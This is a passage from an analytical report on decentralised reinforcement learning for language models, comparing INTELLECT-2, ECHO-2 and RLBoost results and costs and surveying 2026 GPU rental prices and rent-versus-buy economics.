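| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 | 65.1 |
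| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 | 64.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 | 71.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 | 82.7 |

INTELLECT-2 roughly matched R1 in maths with a twentieth of the weights, but its base model, QwQ-32B, had already done so. In *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), Prime Intellect accepted that large general gains were hard to get from a model that had already undergone so much RL, and suggested that a better base model, or better data and environments, would be needed.

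Even the small gains may be noise. The largest, 2.2 points on AIME 2024, is two thirds of one question. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that another 32-billion-weight model, distilled from R1, scored 70.0% on the same contest with one random seed and 75.0% with another. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives QwQ-32B's scores as 79.5% on AIME 2024 and 69.5% on AIME 2025, both higher than the scores Jaghouar and colleagues reported for INTELLECT-2. The test settings differed, so this doesn't make INTELLECT-2 the worse model. On AIME 2025, the different settings changed QwQ-32B's score by 4.7 points, compared with a change of 0.1 points from Prime Intellect's training.

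Kryś and colleagues, however, report that INTELLECT-2 "seems to underperform" its base model, citing an independent re-evaluation by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The tables in that paper give no scores for either model, so the size of the shortfall is unclear, and a small one would mean little because these tests are noisy. The safest conclusion is that neither model has been reliably shown to be better than the other.

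### Whether dispersal was to blame

Kryś and colleagues caution that the disappointing result might come from the decentralised training or from flaws that affect RL on language models in general.

Decent evidence supports the second explanation. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds for each AIME score. Most of the models made by adding RL to R1's small distilled models showed no significant improvement over their starting points. Light-R1, for example, went from 52.3% to 53.0% on AIME 2024. DeepScaleR was the exception, but its gain on that contest was 8.3 points in the retest, down from the 14.3 its developers reported. RL produced clear gains on base models that had not yet learned to reason. So a developer who adds more RL to a finished reasoning model should expect to gain little, wherever the GPUs are.

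The most obvious way dispersal could harm training is by making rollouts stale. INTELLECT-2's rollouts came from weights at least two batches old, and since each batch produced eight weight updates, they were at least 16 updates behind. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues repeated part of DeepScaleR's training with delays of up to four steps, and the rewards rose as quickly as with no delay. This is only partly reassuring, because the test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of 2,048 tokens, whereas INTELLECT-2 had 32 billion parameters and a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

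Several other features of the run could have held the model back:

- **An unstable starting point.** In trial runs, training on QwQ-32B went wrong sooner than training on R1's distilled 32-billion-weight model, although both descend from the same Qwen2.5 base. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect QwQ's earlier RL. Their trial runs all collapsed eventually, and their remedies mostly postponed the collapse.
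- **Easy problems.** Prime Intellect chose its 285,000 maths and programming tasks partly by removing those that a 7-billion-weight model usually solved. QwQ-32B is much stronger, so it probably found many of the remaining ones easy too.
- **A second objective.** The model was also supposed to think for a requested number of tokens. A correct answer earned 1 point, and every token above or below the target cost 0.0003, so a correct answer that missed by 3,300 tokens earned about as much as a wrong one of exactly the right length. The model never learned to keep to the target, and the penalty may have diluted what it learned about maths.

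Jaghouar and colleagues do not report the comparison needed to settle the matter. It would require training the same 32-billion-parameter model twice with the same recipe, once with rollouts generated on contributed GPUs and once with rollouts generated next to the learner.

### What the run proved

INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that strangers' GPUs, connected over the ordinary internet, can keep a learner of this size supplied. In an experiment with short target lengths, enough checked rollouts for a batch arrived 22 minutes after the weights went out, and the learner took 22 minutes to train on them. In the main run, with longer targets, these steps took 29 and 21 minutes. The learner would have had to wait if the contributors had finished one batch before starting the next, but Jaghouar and colleagues report that it was almost never idle. Machines could join and leave without stopping the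 run, and the model's scores on its training tasks rose significantly.

INTELLECT-2 was less decentralised than the publicity implied. Prime Intellect controlled the learner, the relay servers, the validators and the software that assigned the work, so a government could have stopped the project by contacting that one company. Jaghouar and colleagues list the central coordination as a possible single point of failure. Kryś and colleagues, who define "decentralised" training as having no central coordinator, wrote in 2025 that no training system had fully achieved it.

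The run provides much less evidence about the capital barrier, mainly because it started from QwQ-32B, which already scored 76.6% on AIME 2024. Alibaba had paid for both the pre-training and the RL that turned the base model into a reasoning model, so the free weights supplied nearly all of INTELLECT-2's ability. A developer starting from an ordinary base model would also have to pay for that earlier RL, and the INTELLECT-2 run did not measure its cost.

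Contributed GPUs also complicate the comparison between renting and owning. If the owners donated GPU time, Prime Intellect saved money, but the owners still paid for the electricity and hardware. This subsidy would lower the barrier for other developers only if they could attract similar donations. If the owners expect payment, the developer is renting, and the comparison depends on whether scattered GPUs are cheaper than a cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues did not measure this, though researchers have measured the savings from consumer cards in later systems.

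Even if all the rollouts were free, the developer would still have to pay for the learner, which accounts for about a fifth of the computation, and for the environments, experiments and staff. If a $142,000 bill were split in proportion to computation, free rollouts would save about $115,000. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a company trying to match OpenAI.

### Runs since INTELLECT-2

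Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, on one centralised cluster instead of contributed GPUs, and the model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, according to *INTELLECT-3* (2025). In 2026 Intel Capital, an investor in the company, gave its next steps as "ever-larger compute clusters" and larger RL runs. Although Prime Intellect had already built all the software for using contributed GPUs, it evidently preferred a cluster when it wanted a better model. This doesn't prove that contributed GPUs had failed.

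Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a later, smaller RL system on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that rewards people for contributing computing power. As in INTELLECT-2, a central learner trains on rollouts from contributors' machines. The model on the live network had 1.5 billion weights, about a twentieth of INTELLECT-2's, and the largest model in the other runs mentioned had 7 billion.

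On Templar Research's network, a single A100 running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts in each six-minute window, while the top paid contributor produced more than 7,000, roughly the output of 55 such GPUs. Templar Research encourages high output from individual contributors by making rewards rise faster than output, partly so that they don't gain by posing as several people. This favours professional operators, so a few of them may end up doing most of the work even though the network is open to anyone.

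Payment also attracts cheats. Some contributors generated answers with a smaller model, then ran the correct model over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint. Others altered the first few words of an answer to include the solution, which shortened the model's reasoning. Templar Research responded by checking whether the correct model would plausibly have chosen each token. The checks still take little compute because validators examine only a sample, but engineers must spend time building a defence against each new trick.

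The contributors generated three to four times as many rollouts as the central learner could use, so the learner was the bottleneck. More contributors would have helped only by giving it a better selection of rollouts. A larger run needs a larger learner, which somebody has to own or rent in one place.

It is uncertain whether anyone surpassed INTELLECT-2 during 2026. Epoch AI's ranking dates from December 2025. INTELLECT-3 ran on a single cluster and grail-v0 used much smaller models, so neither counts. Epoch AI saw no technical obstacle to much larger runs over the internet and thought INTELLECT-3's success made larger decentralised RL runs more likely.

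Epoch AI questions how much computing power decentralised networks can attract. Most of its figures concern pre-training, where the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Templar, the largest active network it found, had about one three-hundredth of the throughput of a leading data centre. Decentralised training had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, and would catch up in five and a half years at those rates. Epoch AI estimated from the size of earlier volunteer projects and the Bitcoin network that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it did not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

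## ECHO-2 and RLBoost and the measured savings from scattered rollouts

INTELLECT-2 did not show whether scattered rollouts are cheaper than rollouts from a single cluster. Direct cost comparisons exist for two later systems, ECHO-2 and RLBoost, and the headline saving in each is roughly a third. With a larger model, ECHO-2 saved only 4.6%.

These differences come from generating rollouts on cheaper GPUs outside the main cluster. They aren't due to free weights or to renting GPUs instead of owning them, since all the runs started from free Qwen weights and used rented GPUs.

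### A small model on gaming cards

ECHO-2 runs the learner on a few data-centre GPUs and generates rollouts on consumer graphics cards rented over the internet. Many of its developers work at Gradient, which makes software for pooling scattered GPUs.

In the main experiment, Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on maths problems. The centralised version used eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of 2020, which alternated between generating rollouts and training. ECHO-2 used four A100s for the learner and a pool of RTX 5090s, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, for the rollouts. An A100 cost $3.06 an hour from Google Cloud in May 2026, and an RTX 5090 cost $0.35 on the marketplace Vast.ai. ECHO-2 matched the centralised version's accuracy on AIME 2024 at 33.3–36.3% lower cost.

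ECHO-2 and centralised training produced about equally good models. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 48.8% with ECHO-2 and to 47.9% with centralised training. The averages over five maths tests were 35.8% and 35.3% respectively, although scores on individual tests differed by up to 7 points in either direction.

Song and colleagues estimated the dollar figures by multiplying GPU-hours in steady running by list prices. The figures can be roughly reconstructed using the worker count from a separate test of failures, in which eight rollout workers were just enough to keep the learner busy. If each worker was one RTX 5090, ECHO-2 would have cost $15.04 an hour, compared with $24.48 for the eight A100s. Each update took 1,631 seconds with ECHO-2 instead of 1,508, so an update would have cost $6.81 instead of $10.26, or 34% less.

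On this reconstruction, the learner's four A100s account for $12.24 of ECHO-2's $15.04 cost, so even free rollouts would save only another 19%.

The saving also depends on a rather expensive baseline. In the same paper, Song and colleagues price an H100 at $2.90 an hour, less than their price for the older A100. Ruan and colleagues count one H100 as equal to two A100s for this kind of work. At that ratio, a developer who replaced the eight A100s with four H100s would cut the bill by 53% without scattering any rollouts. If ECHO-2's learner also moved to H100s, ECHO-2's remaining cost advantage would be about 20%.

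### How many rollout machines the learner needs

A learner waiting for rollouts wastes expensive GPUs, so the developer needs to know how many workers to rent. Song and colleagues derive a simple rule for this number. Let *T* be the time one update takes, *R* the number of rollouts it uses, *k* the number of updates between releases of new weights, and *B* the time to broadcast a release to the workers.

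One release cycle lasts *kT* seconds and uses *kR* rollouts. The rule sets aside *B* seconds of the cycle for the broadcast, which leaves *kT* − *B* seconds for generating the rollouts. The workers' combined rate must therefore satisfy:

*rollouts per second* ≥ *kR* / (*kT* − *B*)

If *B* is at least *kT*, no number of workers is enough. If the broadcast were instant, training would need *R*/*T* workers, so a broadcast that takes time *B* multiplies that number by *kT*/(*kT* − *B*).

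If *k* = 2, *T* = 1,631 seconds and *B* = 1,437 seconds, the cycle lasts 3,262 seconds and 1,825 remain after the broadcast. The developer therefore needs about 1.8 times as many workers as with an instant broadcast. This is only an illustration, because *T* comes from the cost comparison and *B* from a separate experiment with nine machines at mixed prices. When Song and colleagues varied the number of workers, the learner's idle time fell almost to zero near the number the rule predicted.

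The broadcast is slow because the model's 16 gigabytes take 1,280 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second, the limit Song and colleagues set for each worker. In ECHO-2, each worker forwards pieces of the new weights to another worker as they arrive, so the learner does not have to send every worker a full copy. Without this forwarding, the broadcast took 1,830 seconds, the learner waited 132 seconds per update, and each update cost 4% more.

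Choosing the right workers mattered more. ECHO-2 ranks them by price per rollout and activates the cheapest first. Choosing at random from the same pool raised the cost of an update by 15%.

Sending only the changed weights would shorten the broadcast much further. With Ruan and colleagues' 79-fold reduction, *B* would fall to about 18 seconds, and the extra capacity would fall from 79% to less than 1%. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports reductions of up to about 100-fold. Song and colleagues leave sending only the changed weights for future work, and *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that every ECHO-2 worker still receives the full weights.

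### How stale the rollouts can be

Releasing weights less often also reduces the number of workers needed, but it makes the rollouts more stale. By default, ECHO-2 sets *k* to one less than the maximum staleness the user allows. Song and colleagues tried four limits, and the capacity figures below apply the rule to each, with the same *T* and *B* as before.

| Maximum staleness, in updates | Updates per release (*k*) | Workers needed, compared with instant broadcast | Outcome |
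|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.79 times | Stable |
| 4 | 3 | 1.42 times | Stable |
| 6 | 5 | 1.21 times | Stable |
| 11 | 10 | 1.10 times | Training diverged |

Up to a limit of 6, reward and accuracy stayed within roughly 5% of training with fresh rollouts. A limit of 6 also achieves most of the saving in workers. Raising it to 11 would save only another tenth of the workers, even if training still worked.

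Ruan and colleagues found harm at lower staleness when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 800 updates with a lag of one, two or four updates. Its score on AIME 2024, with 16 attempts per problem, fell from 72.8% with a lag of one to 67.4% with two and 63.0% with four. Scores on an easier test differed by less than 2 points. The two experiments used different training problems and measures, and a tolerance of 5% could hide part of such a loss, so a staleness of 6 is not a safe limit for every run.

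A follow-up with the same lead author, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why results differ. It varied the number of updates between releases and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and found that stability depended on the product of the two. In small Llama models, a run with a release every 8 updates was stable at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, while one with a release every 16 updates collapsed at that rate but not at half of it. A developer who wants staler rollouts may therefore have to accept slower learning, and the extra updates this requires would use up some of the money saved on workers.

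Collapse can also come late. With a release every 16 updates and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, Qwen3-8B improved quickly at first, then collapsed after 320 updates. At higher rates it collapsed after 64 or 128 updates, while at 1 × 10⁻⁷ it was still improving after about 800. A short trial can therefore look healthy even when the settings are unsafe. These experiments used plain GRPO, and researchers have proposed corrections that might extend the limit.

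### RLBoost and interruptible GPUs

RLBoost saves money without making rollouts stale. It generates rollouts on spot GPUs, which are spare machines that a cloud company rents out at a large discount and can take back at any moment. Rollout generation can tolerate these interruptions, but the learner needs GPUs that stay available.

In RLBoost, a reserved cluster does all the training and some of the rollouts. At the start of each update, it generates answers for a limited time, then hands the unfinished ones to the spot machines and begins training on the finished ones. A manager collects the answers token by token, so if a machine disappears, another can read the text so far and continue it. When Wu and colleagues interrupted three of six rollout machines partway through an update, this method cut the resulting delay by 76% compared with restarting the answers.

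Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. RLBoost produced 34%, 49% and 28% more training tokens per dollar, respectively, than the reserved cluster alone. ECHO-2's developers report a fall in cost instead, which gives a smaller percentage for the same improvement. Measured that way, RLBoost cut the cost per token by 22–33%.

To make the experiments repeatable, Wu and colleagues switched ordinary cloud machines on and off to match a record of when real spot machines had been available. They used three two-hour stretches of that record. The gains were smallest in the stretch with few machines and frequent interruptions.

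The prices are a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues averaged Amazon's and Google's list prices, which gave $83.79 an hour for a reserved machine with eight H100s and $5.32 for a spot machine with two. That is $10.47 per H100 reserved and $2.66 spot, a discount of 75%. *Spotlight* (2026) gives a similar average discount of 71.5%, so the discount is realistic. But few cost-conscious developers would pay list price. Ruan and colleagues list a reserved cluster of eight H100s at $19.92 an hour, or $2.49 each, which is less than Wu and colleagues' spot price.

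That difference can determine whether spot machines save money. With the 14-billion-weight model, six spot machines raised training speed about 2.25-fold. Adding them lowers the cost per token by 39% at Wu and colleagues' prices, but raises it by 16% if the reserved cluster costs $19.92. The cheaper cluster suits only developers who can use it for the whole minimum term, so a short project might still do better with spot machines. Wu and colleagues calculate that RLBoost saves money only if spot GPUs are at least about 30% cheaper than reserved ones.

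RLBoost also says little about distance. Its rollout machines can be in the same data centre as the learner, and Wu and colleagues leave improvements for links between data centres to future work. The saving comes mainly from renting machines that the owner can take back at any time.

### Why cheap GPUs do not always give cheap rollouts

In their second comparison, Song and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, the model that INTELLECT-2 started from, with ECHO-2 and with Prime Intellect's own training software, Prime-RL. Training ran for 100 updates on one of INTELLECT-2's tasks, with 4,096 rollouts per update and about 4,000 tokens per rollout. Both systems used eight H100s for the learner. Prime-RL generated its rollouts on ten more H100s on a fast local network, while ECHO-2 used 76 RTX 5090s over the internet.

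The appendix gives the total costs, and the hourly bills follow from the prices.

| | Prime-RL | ECHO-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner, per hour | 8 × $2.90 = $23.20 | 8 × $2.90 = $23.20 |
| Rollouts, per hour | 10 × $2.90 = $29.00 | 76 × $0.35 = $26.60 |
| Total, per hour | $52.20 | $49.80 |
| Reported cost of the run | $1,914 | $1,826 |

Both totals imply a run of about 37 hours. Replacing ten data-centre GPUs with 76 gaming cards therefore saved $88, or 4.6%.

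The cost of a rollout is the hardware's hourly price divided by the number of rollouts it produces in an hour. An H100 cost 8.3 times as much per hour as an RTX 5090, but replacing one took 7.6 RTX 5090s, so rollouts became 8% cheaper. Rollouts made up only a little over half the total cost, so the total fell by about 4%.

A small change in rental prices can erase such a narrow margin. ECHO-2 and Prime-RL would cost the same if an H100 rented for $2.66, which is Wu and colleagues' spot price. At the $2.49 that Ruan and colleagues list, ECHO-2 would cost about 4% more.

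Memory is probably the main reason so many cards were needed. The 8-billion-weight model takes up half of an RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes, leaving the rest for working on many answers at once. QwQ-32B's weights take up about 62 gigabytes. They fit on one H100, which has 80, but would almost fill two RTX 5090s, so a practical copy needs at least three RTX 5090s.

Splitting a model over several cards slows it down, because every token has to pass through each card in turn. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that ECHO-2's workers run, and reports that passing data between scattered cards can take much longer than the calculations. The software therefore splits each copy of the model over as few cards as possible and keeps each copy within one region. This reduces the delay, but a card with enough memory to hold the whole model avoids it.

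Small models suit gaming cards much better. *Puro-2B* (2026) found RTX 5090s to be the economical choice even for pre-training, but the cost advantage depended partly on its model having only 2 billion weights.

Song and colleagues warn against confusing the 4.6% with the 33–36%. They argue that the larger figure includes the gain from separating rollouts from the learner, which Prime-RL already does. They also consider 4.6% conservative, because Prime-RL had an ideal local network and its broadcasts would be slower over the internet. But a developer who rents 18 H100s in one data centre can separate rollouts from the learner there and gets the fast network too, so 4.6% is the better estimate of what scattering adds for that developer.

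Gradient's publicity claimed far larger savings. According to ChainCatcher's *Gradient releases the Echo-2 RL framework*, the system cut the cost of RL on a 30-billion-parameter model by 91%, from $4,500 to $425. The paper's comparisons show no saving close to that, and the measured saving on a model of similar size was a twentieth as large.

Ruan and colleagues measured the gain mentioned earlier, of 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar. They found the 1.21 gain with an 8-billion-weight model and the 1.59 gain with a 14-billion-weight model. The larger model needed the equivalent of 12 H100s, but they charged the centralised version for 16 because reserved clusters come in blocks of eight. If they had charged it for 12, the gain would have been about 1.19. Avoiding unused GPUs is a real advantage for a small developer, but it shrinks as runs get larger and fill whole blocks.

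Expressed as a fall in cost for the same amount of training, the results are:

| Comparison | Models | Baseline GPU and hourly price | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, against shared A100s | 8 billion weights | A100, $3.06 | 33–36% |
| Wu and colleagues | 8–32 billion weights | H100, $10.47 | 22–33% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 and 14 billion weights | H100, $2.49 | 17–37% |
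| Song and colleagues, against Prime-RL | 32 billion weights | H100, $2.90 | 4.6% |

The assumed price of an H100 varies more than fourfold, a much larger difference than any of the savings. With a well-priced baseline and no payment for idle GPUs, a reasonable estimate of the savings is 15–20% for small models and about 5% for a 32-billion-weight model, though the 5% comes from a single run. Rental prices have continued to change since these measurements. The savings also reduce costs only once, while leading laboratories' budgets grow every year.

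### Larger models and longer tasks

None of these cost comparisons covers a model above 32 billion weights. Song and colleagues could not afford to test one of 70 billion or more. They expect ECHO-2 to remain workable at that size because a larger model also takes longer to update, which leaves more time for the broadcast. That holds if the learner runs on the same number of GPUs, but a developer with a larger model would probably add more, which would shorten the updates without speeding up the broadcast.

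At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model fills 140 gigabytes and would take over three hours to reach a worker at 100 megabits per second. With a release every two updates, each update would have to last more than an hour and a half for the capacity rule to have a solution. Sending only the changes could reduce the transfer to a few minutes. Ruan and colleagues found that one update changed 1.85% of the weights in a 72-billion-weight model, so the method should work at that size, but the largest model in their full training runs had 14 billion weights.

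Compressing the updates doesn't reduce the memory a worker needs to hold the model. Just storing one copy of DeepSeek's V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, would take 42 RTX 5090s at 16 bits per weight. Lower precision could halve that number, but each token would still have to pass through about 20 machines.

More recent experiments do not settle what happens at this scale. *TensorHub* (2026) describes running rollouts in a second data centre, but for a model of only 9 billion weights and over a connection of up to 200 gigabits per second, 2,000 times as fast as those of ECHO-2's workers. A better way of sending weights shortened each update from 68 to 60 seconds. Cursor's Composer 2, which has 1.04 trillion weights, trained across three GPU regions. Ruan and colleagues say it was spread out because no one region had enough capacity, so the example shows that dispersed RL can work for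 a very large model but does not show that it is cheaper.

Longer answers have mixed effects, but they do make rollouts a larger share of the work, which favours cheap rollout machines. With a steady supply of spot machines, RLBoost's advantage in tokens per dollar grew from 24% to 61% when Wu and colleagues raised the maximum answer length from 5,000 to 14,000 tokens. ECHO-2's tests on the 8-billion-weight model capped answers at 8,192 tokens, so they may understate the saving for small models that reason at length.

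But longer answers also need more memory, because a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token as it writes. The configuration that Wu and colleagues list for Qwen3-32B implies about a quarter of a megabyte per token. An answer of 4,000 tokens therefore needs about 1 gigabyte. An agent's attempt of 500,000 tokens, the length in Mechanize's example, would need about 130 gigabytes if all of it stayed in context, which is more than the combined memory of four RTX 5090s, even before counting the model's weights.

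RLBoost can move an unfinished maths answer to another machine because the answer is only text, but an agent halfway through a software task also has edited files and running programs. The developer must either keep these on a separate, reliable machine or rebuild them after an interruption. The staleness limit can also rule out long attempts. If an update takes 60 seconds, as in the TensorHub experiment, and the limit is six updates, an attempt can last only about six minutes unless the worker can switch to newer weights partway through.

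Song and colleagues tested ECHO-2 on only one interactive task, poker, using a model with 0.6 billion weights. Training enabled the model to beat another language model it had been losing to, but it also started losing to three simple rule-based programs that it had beaten before. The experiment shows that ECHO-2 can connect to an interactive environment, but it did not measure the cost of doing so.

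## The GPU rental market of 2026

The savings measured for ECHO-2 and RLBoost depend on GPU rental prices, which changed a great deal during 2026. By March, small developers often could not find GPUs to rent on any terms. Prices rose again in the autumn, then fell slightly in late November.

### Ways to rent a GPU

A developer can rent GPUs on demand, on interruptible terms or under a contract for a fixed period. On-demand machines usually cost the most per hour, but the developer can stop paying at any time. Interruptible machines, the spot GPUs that RLBoost uses, are cheaper. A one-year contract secures the machines, usually at a lower hourly price, but the developer pays for them even when they sit idle.

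| | On-demand | Interruptible | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 price per hour | $3.92 (November 2026) | About $2.11 (November 2026) | $2.10–2.70 (April 2026) |
| Commitment | None | None | A full year, usually with 25% paid in advance |
| Main risk | No machines free when needed | Losing the machines partway through a run | Paying for idle machines |

The November prices come from *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks the prices that 75 cloud companies advertise. The interruptible price is calculated using the 46% discount that was typical for chips of the H100's generation. The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and cover the middle half of the market.

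A 46% discount is much smaller than the 75% in Wu and colleagues' test of RLBoost. Sarı gives a median price of $3.26 for a reserved H100, which makes an interruptible one about 35% cheaper. That is close to the roughly 30% discount at which RLBoost breaks even, so most of its advantage would have disappeared by November.

Advertised prices are at best a rough guide to what renters pay. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. For the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, the median advertised price in November was $4.61, but completed rentals later that month cost $6.53. Some of the cheap listings may have been for machines that weren't available, since Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100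 listings and 15% of those for the newer B200.

### Rents from October 2025 to December 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. That was still below the $2.70–3.40 of early 2023. SemiAnalysis, which arranges GPU rentals and sells data on them, attributes the rise to AI agents, image and video generation, and the popularity of open-weight models, which also spare small developers the cost of pre-training. Expensive memory chips also led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters.

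Advertised prices did not reflect the shortage. Cloud companies seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises they run out of GPUs. On-demand H100s sold out in February, yet SemiAnalysis' composite index, which draws mainly on market quotes, went from $2.82 in January to $2.80 in March.

Contract terms also became stricter. *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, a summary by gmays, reports that CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, raised its prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract from one year to three. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were no longer necessarily cheaper than on-demand rental, because some buyers would pay extra to be sure of having GPUs later.

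The change in terms matters more to a small developer than the change in price. A run of 100,000 H100-hours, about the size of R1-Zero's, costs $170,000 at the October 2025 contract price and $235,000 at the March price. The extra $65,000 would be significant for a university group, but the group might be able to raise it.

DeepSeek, however, did that training on 512 GPUs in just over a week. If a developer could get 512 H100s only by signing a one-year contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour, it would have to commit $10.5 million, with $2.6 million due in advance. A one-year contract for 16 GPUs would cost $329,000, with $82,000 due in advance, but the run would take more than eight months. Renting therefore lowers the capital barrier only while providers offer short-term rentals.

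Higher rents also make freely available model weights more valuable. Training DeepSeek's V3-Base took 2.66 million GPU-hours, which would cost $4.5 million at $1.70 an hour and $6.3 million at $2.35.

Rollouts stayed cheap per token despite all this. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimated in September that running open-weight models on rented GPUs cost $0.12–0.35 per million output tokens. At that price, the 32 million tokens in Mechanize's example of one RL task would cost $4 to $11 instead of $480. The estimate assumes GPUs that are always busy, which is rare in RL, and it predates most of the autumn rise. But even at several times the price, the environment would often cost more than the rollouts.

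Rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 that includes the B200 and B300, rose much more than H100 rents. gmays puts Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour in the spring, and the B200 reached about $9.95 on Ornn's index in November. Completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October. The H100's smaller memory is probably part of the reason for the difference, since large models fit on it less easily. Models of 8 or 14 billion weights don't need the newer chips, so anyone training them can use the cheaper H100s.

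Ornn's prices, which come from completed rentals, then fell. The news report *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, posted by SpaceX资讯 (2026), gives the November prices and the percentage falls, from which the peak prices can be calculated.

| Chip | Peak price per hour | 23 November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | About $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |
| H200 | About $7.80 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |
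| B200 | About $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 8.8% |

Several outlets reported that week that SpaceX had cut prices for the GPUs it rents out in its own data centres. Their reports were all based on one note that SemiAnalysis sent to clients. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, SpaceX reduced the rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, roughly what Anthropic and Google were already paying for large ones. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market price.

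Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, confirmed part of this on 28 November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him saying that deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive and the company's average price was rising. Musk is not a neutral source on his own company's prices, but his account is compatible with SemiAnalysis's because SemiAnalysis was describing small clusters. R1's 512 GPUs would have counted as a small deployment.

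The fall looks modest so far. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that, on another measure, the B200 recovered to $9.52 in the last week of November. According to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that the decline was a one-off that followed new American limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. In early December Ornn put the B200 at $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier, while SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, up from $5.52. Both figures rose over the autumn, but Ornn's was about a third higher in December.

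### Renting against buying

High rents make buying more attractive, provided that the owner can keep the GPUs busy. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor's newsletter, puts the price of a B200 at $40,000. Suppose its share of the server and network costs another $20,000, and that electricity and space cost $0.50 an hour whether or not the chip is working. If the rent is *p* dollars an hour and the developer uses the chip for a fraction *u* of the time, buying becomes cheaper after this many hours:

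*hours* = 60,000 / (*u* × *p* − 0.50)

The table applies this to the two December prices and to the spring price of $4.08.

| Share of time in use | Rent of $8.92 | Rent of $6.62 | Rent of $4.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 50% | 21 months | 29 months | 53 months |
| 10% | 17 years | 42 years | Never |

The top left figure is close to the estimate in 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) that cloud companies recover the cost of a chip in about nine months. A small developer who trains models occasionally is clearly better off renting. One who could keep a machine busy half the time would save money by buying after about two years, if rental prices held up.

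GPU prices may not hold up. Temple 8 argues that rising memory prices will make a B200 more expensive to replace, which would protect its resale value. However, Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of new AI chips will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and SpaceX is already offering H200s for next year at less than today's rent. The return for a buyer who spends $60,000 per GPU in December 2026 depends on which effect is stronger.

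A small developer would probably have to buy its GPUs with cash. An eight-GPU machine costs $480,000 on these assumptions, and according to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan*, most banks will lend against GPUs only when a customer or guarantor with a strong credit rating backs the project. A start-up that has no such backer and can't pay cash has to rent.

That puts the start-up at a disadvantage for every hour of training. Four years of continuous use would cost an owner about $78,000 per GPU, while a renter paying $8.92 an hour throughout would spend about $313,000, four times as much. The gap will be smaller if rents fall, and large laboratories also rent much of their computing, though on better terms. Renting spares a developer the upfront capital, but the premium for renting rose in 2026. Cottier and colleagues' older estimates had renters paying only about twice what owners did.

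### Hosted RL services

A developer who doesn't want to manage GPUs can use a hosted RL service. The developer supplies the model, the tasks and a way of scoring attempts, and the service runs the rollouts and the learner. Prime Intellect made its service, Lab, generally available in May 2026. By then, customers had run more than 10,000 training jobs on it, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*.

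Prime Intellect used to offer a shared service for training LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Several customers training adapters can share one running copy of the base model, so the provider can fill its GPUs with many small jobs. By October 2026 Prime Intellect had closed the shared service to new runs. Customers now pay by the GPU-hour or take a dedicated cluster, and they can update all of a model's weights, a feature still in beta.

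Tinker is a training service from Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Customers write their own training method, and the company runs it on its machines. When the service launched in October 2025, it supported only LoRA adapters, and the company charged by the token.

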